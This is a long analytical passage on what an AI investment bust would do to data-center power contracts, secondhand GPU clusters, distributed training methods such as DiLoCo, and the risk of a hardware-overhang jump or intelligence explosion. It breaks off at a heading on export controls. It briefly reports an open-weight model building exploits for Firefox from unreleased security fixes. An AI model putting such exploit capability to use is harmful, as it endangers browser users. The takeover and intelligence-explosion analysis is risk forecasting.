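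Estimates of how many data centers are under construction differ. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that builders had started on only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States in 2026. SemiAnalysis disputes this because its satellite images show that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. If SemiAnalysis is right, fewer projects are still only plans, and more would be left half-built if construction suddenly stopped.

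### Who pays for power that nobody uses

A data center may also need new power plants and transmission lines. Utilities usually recover the cost through customers' bills over several decades. If the data center never opens, the utility's other customers may have to pay for equipment they don't need, unless regulators make the utility's shareholders bear the loss or the developer has agreed to cover it.

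The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin tried to prevent this in April 2026 by changing a proposed contract between the utility We Energies and its largest customers. According to the commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026), data centers must sign up for at least 15 years and pay the full cost of the power plants that serve them. The commission rejected an option to let them pay only 75 percent. It also lowered the size at which the rules apply from 500 megawatts to 100, and told the utility to keep transmission costs from shifting to other customers.

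Suppose We Energies builds a $1 billion power plant for a data center and spreads the cost evenly over 30 years. Under the rejected option, other customers might have had to pay $250 million of that even if the data center stayed open for all 30 years. The commission's chair, Summer Strand, said the option would have exposed them to "a lot of risk and uncertainty," according to WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs*. Under the approved rules, those customers would owe nothing while the contract lasted. But if the data center left after 15 years, $500 million of the cost would remain, and the utility would need another customer for the power.

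The larger danger is that a customer will go bankrupt in its second year. A bankrupt company can usually abandon a contract, leaving the utility to claim its losses alongside other creditors. The contract then protects households only if the customer has posted collateral or a strong parent company has guaranteed its payments. Microsoft, whose Mount Pleasant campus comes under the We Energies rules, is a much safer customer than a new developer with one site. Smaller projects can also fall outside the rules. A 72-megawatt campus like the one in Manassas would be below Wisconsin's threshold.

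Other utilities may negotiate different terms. Wisconsin Power & Light proposed an individual contract with its data center customer instead of one set of rules for all data centers, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2026).

Long power contracts could also affect which buildings a buyer would finish. If a solvent owner owes the same minimum payment whether or not its data center opens, that payment is no reason to stop building. Someone buying the site out of bankruptcy can choose whether to take on the contract, and may decline to buy an otherwise useful building if it comes with 15 years of payments.

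### Which sites buyers would want

Equipped halls with working power would probably sell first, especially near cities, and would still be worth something even if rents fell sharply. The value of a building shell would depend much more on the buyer. A company that could borrow cheaply and use the space itself might finish a shell if the power equipment had already arrived, but a landlord without a tenant probably couldn't.

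Land with a firm grid connection could sit unused for years and still attract a buyer, as the mining sites did. It would be worth much less if the utility had only promised power, because a utility that had lost its expected customers might postpone building the line. Remote sites where construction had barely begun and no tenant had signed would be the most likely to stay abandoned.

China's experience suggests that some finished buildings would also stay empty even if demand returned, because new investment might again go to better locations and newer designs.

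## What secondhand clusters could train

A buyer with a working cluster and enough power could use it to train a new model. The size of a training run is a simple product:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Clusters never reach their peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of peak, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would perform

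10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second. The 9,600 A100s in the supercomputer on eBay would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time, just under the threshold for extra duties under EU law.

Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, almost as many chip-days as 10,000 H100s would use in 90 days. McNulty notes that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, so reaching 40 percent utilization would take skilled operators. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes only 30 percent for Microsoft's huge Fairwater site in Atlanta. At that rate, the 10,000-H100 run would shrink to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But H100s can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and some developers now use it for training.

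In 2023 either cluster would have been impressive. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that year, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, took almost 10^27, according to Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest run it knows of, but its list seems to predate Astra. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the Fairwater site could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month in late 2025. The site would finish the H100 run in about two days.

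The table adds the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic declined to keep renting from SpaceX, assuming they could all work on one job. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100.

| 90 days at 40 percent of peak | 9,600 A100s | 10,000 H100s | 50,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 9 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Compared with GPT-4 | 0.4 times | 1.5 times | 7 times |
| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | 1% | 3% | 15% |
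| Rent at autumn 2026 prices | $33 million | $59 million | $540 million |
| Rent after an 80% fall | $7 million | $12 million | $108 million |

RunPod rents the A100 for $1.59 an hour and the H100 for $2.74, and SpaceX's asking price for the H200 is about $5. At those prices, the same training costs almost twice as much on A100s as on H100s, because the A100 rents for 58 percent as much but has less than a third of the speed. The A100 did better in Ornn's inference tests, where arithmetic speed matters less.

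Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be easier to train than Astra. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. DeepSeek v3, a strong open-weight model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In 90 days, the A100 cluster could do almost three training runs of that size and the H100 cluster could do nine. Newer open-weight models probably took more compute to train.

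The owner of a small cluster could also train for longer. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and in nine months the H100 cluster could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI also finds that the computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the computation in the largest runs would more than double during the extra six months, which would cancel most of the gain unless the bust had also slowed the leading developers.

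### What the rent does not cover

Before the final training run, companies also use computing to test ideas at different scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release, according to Epoch AI. If that work took twice as much computing as the final run, the H100 cluster would be busy for nine months instead of three.

Computing power does not make up for skipping experiments. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found by experimenting. Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor, expects total training bills to keep growing even if the final run eventually costs almost nothing, partly because AI can now help researchers run more experiments,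 according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026).

Epoch AI points out that a competitor could match the leaders' results for a fraction of the original cost by copying what worked. The savings depend on how much the leaders publish and whether their former employees are looking for work, as they might be after a bust.

Those employees would still be expensive. If we assume a team of 50 people at $500,000 each, it would cost $25 million a year, about twice the rent for the H100 run after an 80 percent fall. Cheap chips would therefore help a group that already had a team much more than a group that had to hire one.

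The H100 run would also need roughly 10 trillion tokens of text. That figure follows from a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which for 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a model with roughly 500 billion parameters. Free collections of web text can supply much of that. The best developers add material they have bought, written or generated, which a bankruptcy sale of chips wouldn't include.

Once a company's model has users, the company needs computing power to answer them as well as to train new models. Even SpaceX, which owns some of the largest clusters in the world, doesn't have enough for both. In early December 2026 Elon Musk advertised for GPUs to run Grok, so that all the capacity at Colossus 2 that SpaceX had not rented out could go to training. He wanted only GB300s that were already running, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix.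 A company with a single secondhand cluster would have to rent more machines, stop training, or publish its model and let other people run it.

### Training across distant sites

Many leftover clusters would have far fewer than 10,000 GPUs. A developer might try to combine several to train a large model, but in ordinary training the clusters must exchange data after every batch, and the links between cities are slow. Epoch AI calculates that for a model as large as DeepSeek v3, each exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

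DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many batches, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends that difference.
4. The system averages the differences, updates the shared model and gives every site the new version.

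The average difference across M sites is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_shared − θ_m), where θ_shared is the shared starting model and θ_m is site m's copy after training. The update uses Δ as a direction and keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than adopting the plain average. Exchanging every 500 batches instead of every batch cuts the data sent by a factor of 500 and makes the model only slightly worse.

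Later versions also shrink each message. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the largest changes, rounded them to 2 bits, and saved the rest for later rounds, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. In each round, about 17 participants, each with at least eight B200s, trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with the hardware could join or leave, and an automatic check determined whose work was included.

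| Run | Parameters | Computation (FLOP) | Efficiency or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 18% of the time lost to exchanges |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | no better than guessing on a standard knowledge test |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | brief test | 7.7% higher prediction error |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5% of the time lost to exchanges |
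| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 40 days on 330 machines |

Most of the computation figures assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DiLoCoX has the most parameters, but 0G, the company that presented it, says the test ran for only 4,000 steps on a simulated slow network. Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (2026), is the smallest model here, but most of its contributors used consumer GPUs. The method splits the model between machines, so no machine has to hold all of it.

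Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. That was a big advance for training over the internet. However, 10,000 H100s in one place could complete the same training run in about a day and a half, and GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

Besides the time spent on exchanges, splitting a run across sites wastes computing because copies that train separately diverge, so each FLOP improves the shared model less. Epoch AI estimates that a run across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run at one site to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a run at one site.

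Under this rule, splitting up chips wastes much more computing when the pieces are small. Four separate clusters of 10,000 H100s would need about 1.3 times as much computing as a single cluster to get the same result, so together they would train like about 30,000 H100s in one building. If a creditor scattered 10,000 H100s around the world as 1,250 separate servers, they would need about four times as much computing and would train like 2,500 H100s in one building. A single server also couldn't hold a 500-billion-parameter model while training it.

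The penalty for training across a few sites may be smaller than that. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, matched ordinary training with eight separate groups of chips on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In this version, a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others, because a coordinator combines whatever updates have arrived. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. The team has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

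The method suits secondhand hardware because different groups can use different chips. Google DeepMind (2026) combined two generations of TPU in one run and says the approach can turn "stranded resources into useful capacity." So far, Google has shown this only with its own chips and network, and with models far smaller than the best models.

Training a model across several sites is much easier for one company than for unrelated owners pooling their machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes this distinction and notes that several AI labs already train across data centers. A single owner can lease fast fiber between its sites, choose matching equipment and trust every machine. In a bust, the most likely user of scattered clusters would therefore be a company that had bought three or four large ones.

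Volunteer projects would need far more hardware to catch up with the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation in their runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, four times as fast as at the frontier, but thought the projects were unlikely to catch up this decade. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table kept up that pace. Cheap GPUs could help, though slow connections and the large number of sites would still hamper the runs.

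### What the rent gap suggests

If several small clusters were as good as a large one, customers would rent whichever was cheaper until the prices per GPU converged. In late 2026 those prices seemed to be diverging. SpaceX cut rents for small Blackwell clusters by as much as 35 percent, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times. Musk said rents for large, tightly connected clusters were still rising.

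Musk sells large clusters, so he isn't a neutral source. His own search for GPUs to run Grok makes the claim a little more credible, but a shortage of all ready-to-use GPUs would also explain that search. Baker, who isn't neutral either because he was an early Nvidia investor, supports Musk. He says companies can't find enough systems of 1,024 GPUs or more, even when they offer more than November's prices. His threshold is much lower than Musk's 5,000 GPUs, which suggests that the quality of the network matters more than the number of chips.

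However, SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of the contracts, as Phoenix reports. Until then, leading AI developers and hyperscalers had taken nearly all new chips on contracts of up to five years. More supply is now coming, including over 600 megawatts from an Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies, mostly for contracts of one to three years. A buyer could already reserve a large cluster of 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price, so the shortage may be mainly of large clusters that are available immediately.

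The rent gap is moderate evidence that most customers can't yet replace one large cluster with several small ones. It also gives creditors a reason to keep clusters whole. But a bust would reduce demand from the companies that rent the largest clusters, so the premium could disappear by the time creditors tried to collect it.

### Running and adapting existing models

Small clusters are much more useful to people who don't need to train a large model from scratch, because they can download an open-weight model and run it. DeepSeek v3 needs about 670 gigabytes of memory with its parameters stored in 8 bits. That is slightly too much for eight H100s but fits easily on eight H200s. A 4-bit version fits on either. After an 80 percent fall from October's price, a server with eight H100s would rent for about $4.40 an hour, or less than $40,000 a year.

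What such a server could do depends on how good the available models are. In a test described in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The test required no model training, and lower server rents would let people attempt many more such tasks, harmful or useful.

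They could also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on examples of the work they want. Lidin and colleagues used 14.8 billion tokens to turn Covenant-72B into a chatbot. That takes about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or around three days on 64 H100s. Renting them would cost about $12,000 at October's price, or $2,500 after an 80 percent fall.

Reinforcement learning, another kind of further training, works well on scattered machines. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so separate servers can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to improve an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and producing the attempts took four times as much computing as adjusting the model, Epoch AI reports.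 For this work, a few hundred servers from a bankruptcy sale could work nearly as well as a single cluster.

### How many more developers, and how far behind

Frontier-adjacent compute means enough connected accelerators to train a model a year or two behind the best. A training run two years behind GPT-6 Astra would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the slower rate from GPT-4 to Astra, roughly threefold a year. A developer would need between 13,000 and 36,000 H100s to finish such a run in 90 days.

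On the same assumptions, a developer with 50,000 H200s would be one to two years behind Astra in training computation. With 10,000 H100s the gap would be two to three years, and with 9,600 A100s three to four. The developer's models might be less far behind, because it could use better methods than OpenAI had in 2023. They could be further behind if it lacked the leaders' unpublished methods and could not afford many experiments.

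There would be enough hardware for many more developers. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to about 41 million a year later. If the five hyperscalers still own 71 percent of that total, everyone else owns about 12 million. Suppose a bust put 5 percent of those 12 million, or 600,000, up for sale in intact clusters. That would be enough to give between 16 and 46 developers frontier-adjacent compute.

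Far fewer new developers would probably appear. Hyperscalers and existing AI developers would buy some of the clusters, and most other bidders would lack an experienced team or the money for experiments. Perhaps five to ten new developers, many of them companies that already train smaller models, could train models one to three years behind the best. They would have plenty of competition, since Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have passed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027. Thousands of smaller groups could afford to run and fine-tune any models these developers published.

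## Whether idle hardware would cause a jump when funding returns

While money was scarce, few developers could afford the largest training runs that their machines allowed. Once investors returned, many could start such runs at the same time, on existing clusters and with software that had improved for two or three years. Some writers on AI risk worry that AI would then improve very suddenly. They use the term "hardware overhang" for computing hardware beyond what AI development is using.

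### Where the idea came from

The idea began as a worry that AI software would arrive long after the hardware needed to run it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about it in 2012, and *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang" in which computers keep getting cheaper while the software for human-level AI proves extremely hard to write. By the time someone writes it, there is enough cheap computing power to run vast numbers of copies, and AIs soon outnumber people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such overhangs in his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, as one reason AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it.

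*Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a similar definition and describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive and the first powerful AIs are rare for some time. How much hardware is left over also depends on how much each AI needs. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that simulated human brains might be less efficient than other AI and so leave less hardware unused. In an earlier session, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a participant thought that AI had probably used up its hardware overhang already, and that an overhang can only happen once. The boom has strengthened the case that the overhang is used up, since developers have been buying chips about as fast as factories can make them.

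More recently, the argument has become an objection to pausing AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while developers were barred from building stronger AI. When the pause ended, developers would use all the improvements at once, and AI would advance explosively. Bostrom thinks this would be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

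Supporters of slowing AI down share the concern. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants governments to limit the pace of AI development. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a long international agreement to do so would build up "dry tinder," meaning computing power that developers aren't using to make AI more capable. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use it for a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities. The group therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction," under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centers if the other broke the deal.

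*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organization Forethought, examines the AI Futures Project's plan to pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. If the deal to pause failed in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks, and if it failed in 2040, the explosion might take a day.

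### Why a bust differs from a pause

All of these warnings depend on hardware growing during the wait. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the mechanism an exact form. In Gan's main scenario, a lab's computing power doubles every six months, and the lab normally spends half of it on making AI more capable. If the lab waits and then repeats the progress it would have made, the share it needs is

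share after waiting = normal share × e^(−G × waiting time),

where G is the growth rate of its computing power. After a year's wait, the lab needs only an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Gan would like the lab to use the rest for safety research, but a less careful lab could use it to go faster.

In a bust, G would be around zero or negative. If 9 percent of a lab's chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, then after a year it would have less to spare than before, because repeating the same path would take about 55 percent of the remaining chips, even if growth then resumed at the old rate.

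| | Pause on stronger AI | Investment bust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | continues, perhaps rapidly | falls sharply |
| Existing chips | serve customers, help safety research or wait | serve customers at lower rents, or wait |
| Training stronger models | forbidden | continues at companies that can pay |
| Software research | depends on the rule | loses money and staff |
| How it ends | the rule lapses or collapses | investors regain confidence, probably gradually |

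The third row matters almost as much as the first. Under a strict pause, nobody releases a stronger model for years, so the next one can be much better. In a bust, Google or another solvent company would probably keep training and releasing models. Each release would include some of the accumulated software progress, so people would see several modest improvements instead of one large one.

A bust is more like an alternative that Forethought considers, which is to ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Forethought leans toward trying that first because it prevents a buildup of chips that could cause a jump later. If 9 percent of chips failed each year for two years, 83 percent of the hardware would remain, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take nearly two months longer, according to the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb. If hardware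 instead grew 2.6-fold a year over those two years, as it has recently, the same explosion would take about three months. Neither estimate accounts for changes in software.

Forethought also worries about how many projects could carry out a dangerously fast explosion. A bust could increase that number, because sales of large clusters might give several new developers enough computing power to try, even if the world's total stopped growing.

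### What would have to be true

Idle hardware could cause a jump only if it survived the bust. Most of it would survive a short one, even without repairs. The clusters would also have to keep their power supply and stay together, because chips scattered around the world as single servers are much less useful for training. Scattered chips could still run many copies of a model that someone else had trained.

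The most serious objection is that working chips wouldn't sit idle for long. Because a chip costs so little to keep running, owners would cut rents until customers found a use for most of the machines. Many of China's new AI centers did stay largely idle, but often because they had unsuitable chips or were in the wrong place. These machines would not be much use for a sudden training run either.

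This objection is strong against the claim that chips would sit idle, but weaker against the more general argument, because chips in use can also be part of an overhang. AI Impacts counts any hardware that people can divert to powerful AI. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers. Those chips would be in use all day, but if the rule ended, the developer could move them to training.

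Whether idle hardware caused a jump would depend on how quickly existing customers gave up their chips. Customers renting from SpaceX can lose theirs on 90 days' notice, while other contracts run for up to five years. A customer who was making money with a chip would also bid to keep it. Returning investors would push rents up, so computing could stop being cheap just as developers got the money to use it.

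For a jump to happen, somebody would also have to gather enough chips for one purpose. A startup would have to bid against every other developer whose funding had returned. A hyperscaler such as Google could do it faster by moving machines it already owns from cloud customers to its AI lab as contracts expired. But it would lose the rent from those customers, and it could do the same without a bust.

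Finally, software would have to improve while the chips were idle, and developers use chips to improve software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If most chips were idle, researchers would be running fewer experiments and software would probably improve more slowly. A large overhang would therefore require one group to make good progress on its own machines while another group's machines were mostly idle.

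### A two-year example

Effective compute, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software, gives a rough measure of the possible jump. Suppose it is 1 when the bust begins and the bust lasts two years. Then

effective compute = (yearly change in hardware)² × (yearly change in software efficiency)².

In the bust, 9 percent of chips fail each year and nobody repairs or replaces them, so the amount of working hardware shrinks to 0.91 times its previous level each year. Without a bust, it grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, a more conservative estimate than the 3.3 that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

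The pace of software progress is much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given capability has been falling. These include threefold a year for pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, and 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for the whole training process. Another study they cite puts the yearly gain in pretraining at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for models at the frontier. All these estimates cover years when computing power was growing quickly, so they can only illustrate what might happen in a bust.

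| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Effective compute after a two-year bust | After two years without a bust |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 | 15 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.2 | 42 |
| 3-fold | 7.5 | 61 |
| 3.5-fold | 10 | 83 |
| 10-fold | 83 | 676 |

If software efficiency tripled every year, a developer that had trained nothing in the two years since the bust began could use 7.5 times as much effective compute for its next model as for its last. Users would notice the improvement, but it would amount to only about one year's progress, because effective compute would normally grow 7.8-fold a year at these rates.

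In every row, effective compute after the bust is about an eighth of what it would have been. That is probably too optimistic, because the table doesn't account for the bust slowing software progress. If the bust reduced the yearly software gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, effective compute would be 1.9, about 3 percent of the no-bust level of 61. The jump would then equal less than four months of ordinary progress.

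A single developer could do better than the world as a whole by increasing its share of the hardware. To return to the no-bust path, it would need about eight times its old share, which a small developer might manage but a leading one almost certainly couldn't.

A developer could also cause a jump by reallocating its own machines. If it normally used 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs, it could devote all of it to one run and make that run ten times larger. It would have to stop its experiments during the run, and it could have done the same thing before the bust.

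### How much software progress depends on hardware

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and the computing power OpenAI used for research and training each grew at a steady exponential rate.

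Their model makes software progress depend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is software efficiency, E is the computing power used for experiments, λ measures how much additional computing helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon therefore also grows half as fast. When the authors add human researchers to the model and let their numbers keep growing, halving the growth of computing power still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent.

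They also tested one part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Larger training runs produced longer time horizons at about the predicted rate, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest runs. This supports the assumption that more computing produces more capable models. The test provides weaker evidence on whether scarce computing slows the discovery of better methods.

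The historical data can't settle that either, because computing power, staff and time horizons all grew together. Whitfill and colleagues get their result by assuming that experiments are the main constraint on software research. In their model, that assumption also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Their estimate of software progress, 3.5-fold a year, is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

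A bust would be more severe than the slowdown they study, because computing power would stop growing altogether. Their equation gives a rough estimate of the effect over two years. Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.95. The value for β is an assumption, and the value for λ then matches the estimate they cite for the ratio of λ to β at OpenAI. Software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, but progress slows as ideas get harder to find and 9 percent of chips fail each year. After two years, software is 3 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 9 times. Effective compute is about 2.5 times its starting level, a gain that would ordinarily take about five months.

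Developers that still had money might do better, because experiments would get cheaper. If a developer's budget halved while rents fell 80 percent, it could rent 2.5 times as much computing as before. In the same calculation, its software would become 5.8 times as efficient in two years. This single increase in computing would still do less than continued growth, which would make the software 9 times as efficient. If the developer instead lost half its experiments, its software would become only twice as efficient.

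Some software improvements may also depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports tests in which some improvements saved proportionally more computing in large runs than in small ones. Measured efficiency can therefore rise as runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new. The paper suggests that growing computing power, more than a steady stream of discoveries, may explain most algorithmic progress. If so, some progress would stop when the largest runs stopped growing.

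*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite conclusions from two versions of the same analysis. In one, research labor can easily replace computing power, so researchers could make up for a lack of chips. In the other, researchers have to run experiments near the scale of the best models, and more labor helps very little without more computing power. A bust might ease this second constraint slightly, because if the largest training runs stopped growing, experiments near that scale would stop needing more computing power.

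*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, predicts that limits on computing will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that developers will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In a bust, developers would have less to invest but more reason to make their software efficient, as Chinese developers did when they couldn't get the best chips.

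This evidence makes the lower rows of the table unlikely for a bust in which people still do most of the research. Software progress of twofold to sixfold over two years seems more plausible than ninefold, and would leave effective compute at roughly 1.7 to 5.

### If AI does the research

Leftover chips matter more if they can replace researchers as well as run experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A developer that had dismissed half its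 staff in a bust might then lose little research capacity.

However, the AI researchers would run on the same chips as their experiments. They would also face problems that get harder as the easy ones are solved, tasks that AI can't yet do, and training runs that take months. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows whether small experiments will keep predicting what works in large models.

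Whether progress could speed up without new chips depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one. Chan and colleagues express this as r, the return to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI would be improving ten times as fast after about a year and a half. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought also considers it plausible that software progress could accelerate after full automation even with the same amount of hardware.

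In September 2026, AI progress could not yet sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is about 9 percent, and think it has been rising. On those figures, a bust beginning in late 2026 would slow software progress, because AI's contribution could not yet make up for the lost growth in staff and computing.

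Growth in the model also comes from revenue. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. This cycle depends on customers and investors, so a bust would weaken or stop it even if AI kept getting better at research.

The danger therefore arises if AI becomes able to do nearly all the research during the bust or soon after. Software efficiency might then improve tenfold a year or faster, and old chips would be enough for a large jump. If investors could see this happening, they would probably return quickly, which would make a long bust less likely. But a company might keep its progress secret, or its debts might come due before it can earn anything from the new models.

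### How quickly new chips could arrive

Leftover hardware would matter most in the months before factories could deliver new chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long each way of expanding takes, from the start of the project to its use. The estimates don't account for a bust, after which some of the facilities would already exist.

| Way to get more computing power | Usual time | Likely effect of a bust |
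|---|---|---|
| Rent existing GPUs | almost none | more available, until demand returns |
| Buy tens of thousands of GPUs | about half a year | shorter while unsold stock lasts |
| Build a data center | 1 to 2 years | shorter if an empty hall or a shell is for sale |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years | longer if suppliers have cut back |
| Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years | little change |

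If the factories had kept their machines and staff, perhaps by making chips for phones and ordinary computers, they could probably deliver new AI chips in quantity within about a year. A factory that had canceled its expansion would take longer, because the most advanced manufacturing equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and several more months to install and get working reliably.

Once production restarted, the old chips would soon matter less. If factories returned to their output from the last year before a two-year bust, the world's computing power would grow by about two-thirds in a year, even as more chips failed. The new chips would probably also be better, because designers could keep working during the bust.

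Investors might not pay for that much at once. Epoch AI expects them to spend in stages, checking the returns before each expansion, and people who had just lost money would presumably be even more careful. If hardware resumed growing 2.6-fold a year after a two-year bust, it would remain a little over two years behind where it would otherwise have been. Catching up would require factories to expand faster than they did during the boom.

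## Who may buy the chips, and whether anyone would know

Export controls would keep some of the most eager buyers out of a fire sale. The United States restricts where advanced AI chips can go, and those restrictions still apply when a lender repossesses the chips and auctions them.

### When selling a used chip needs a license

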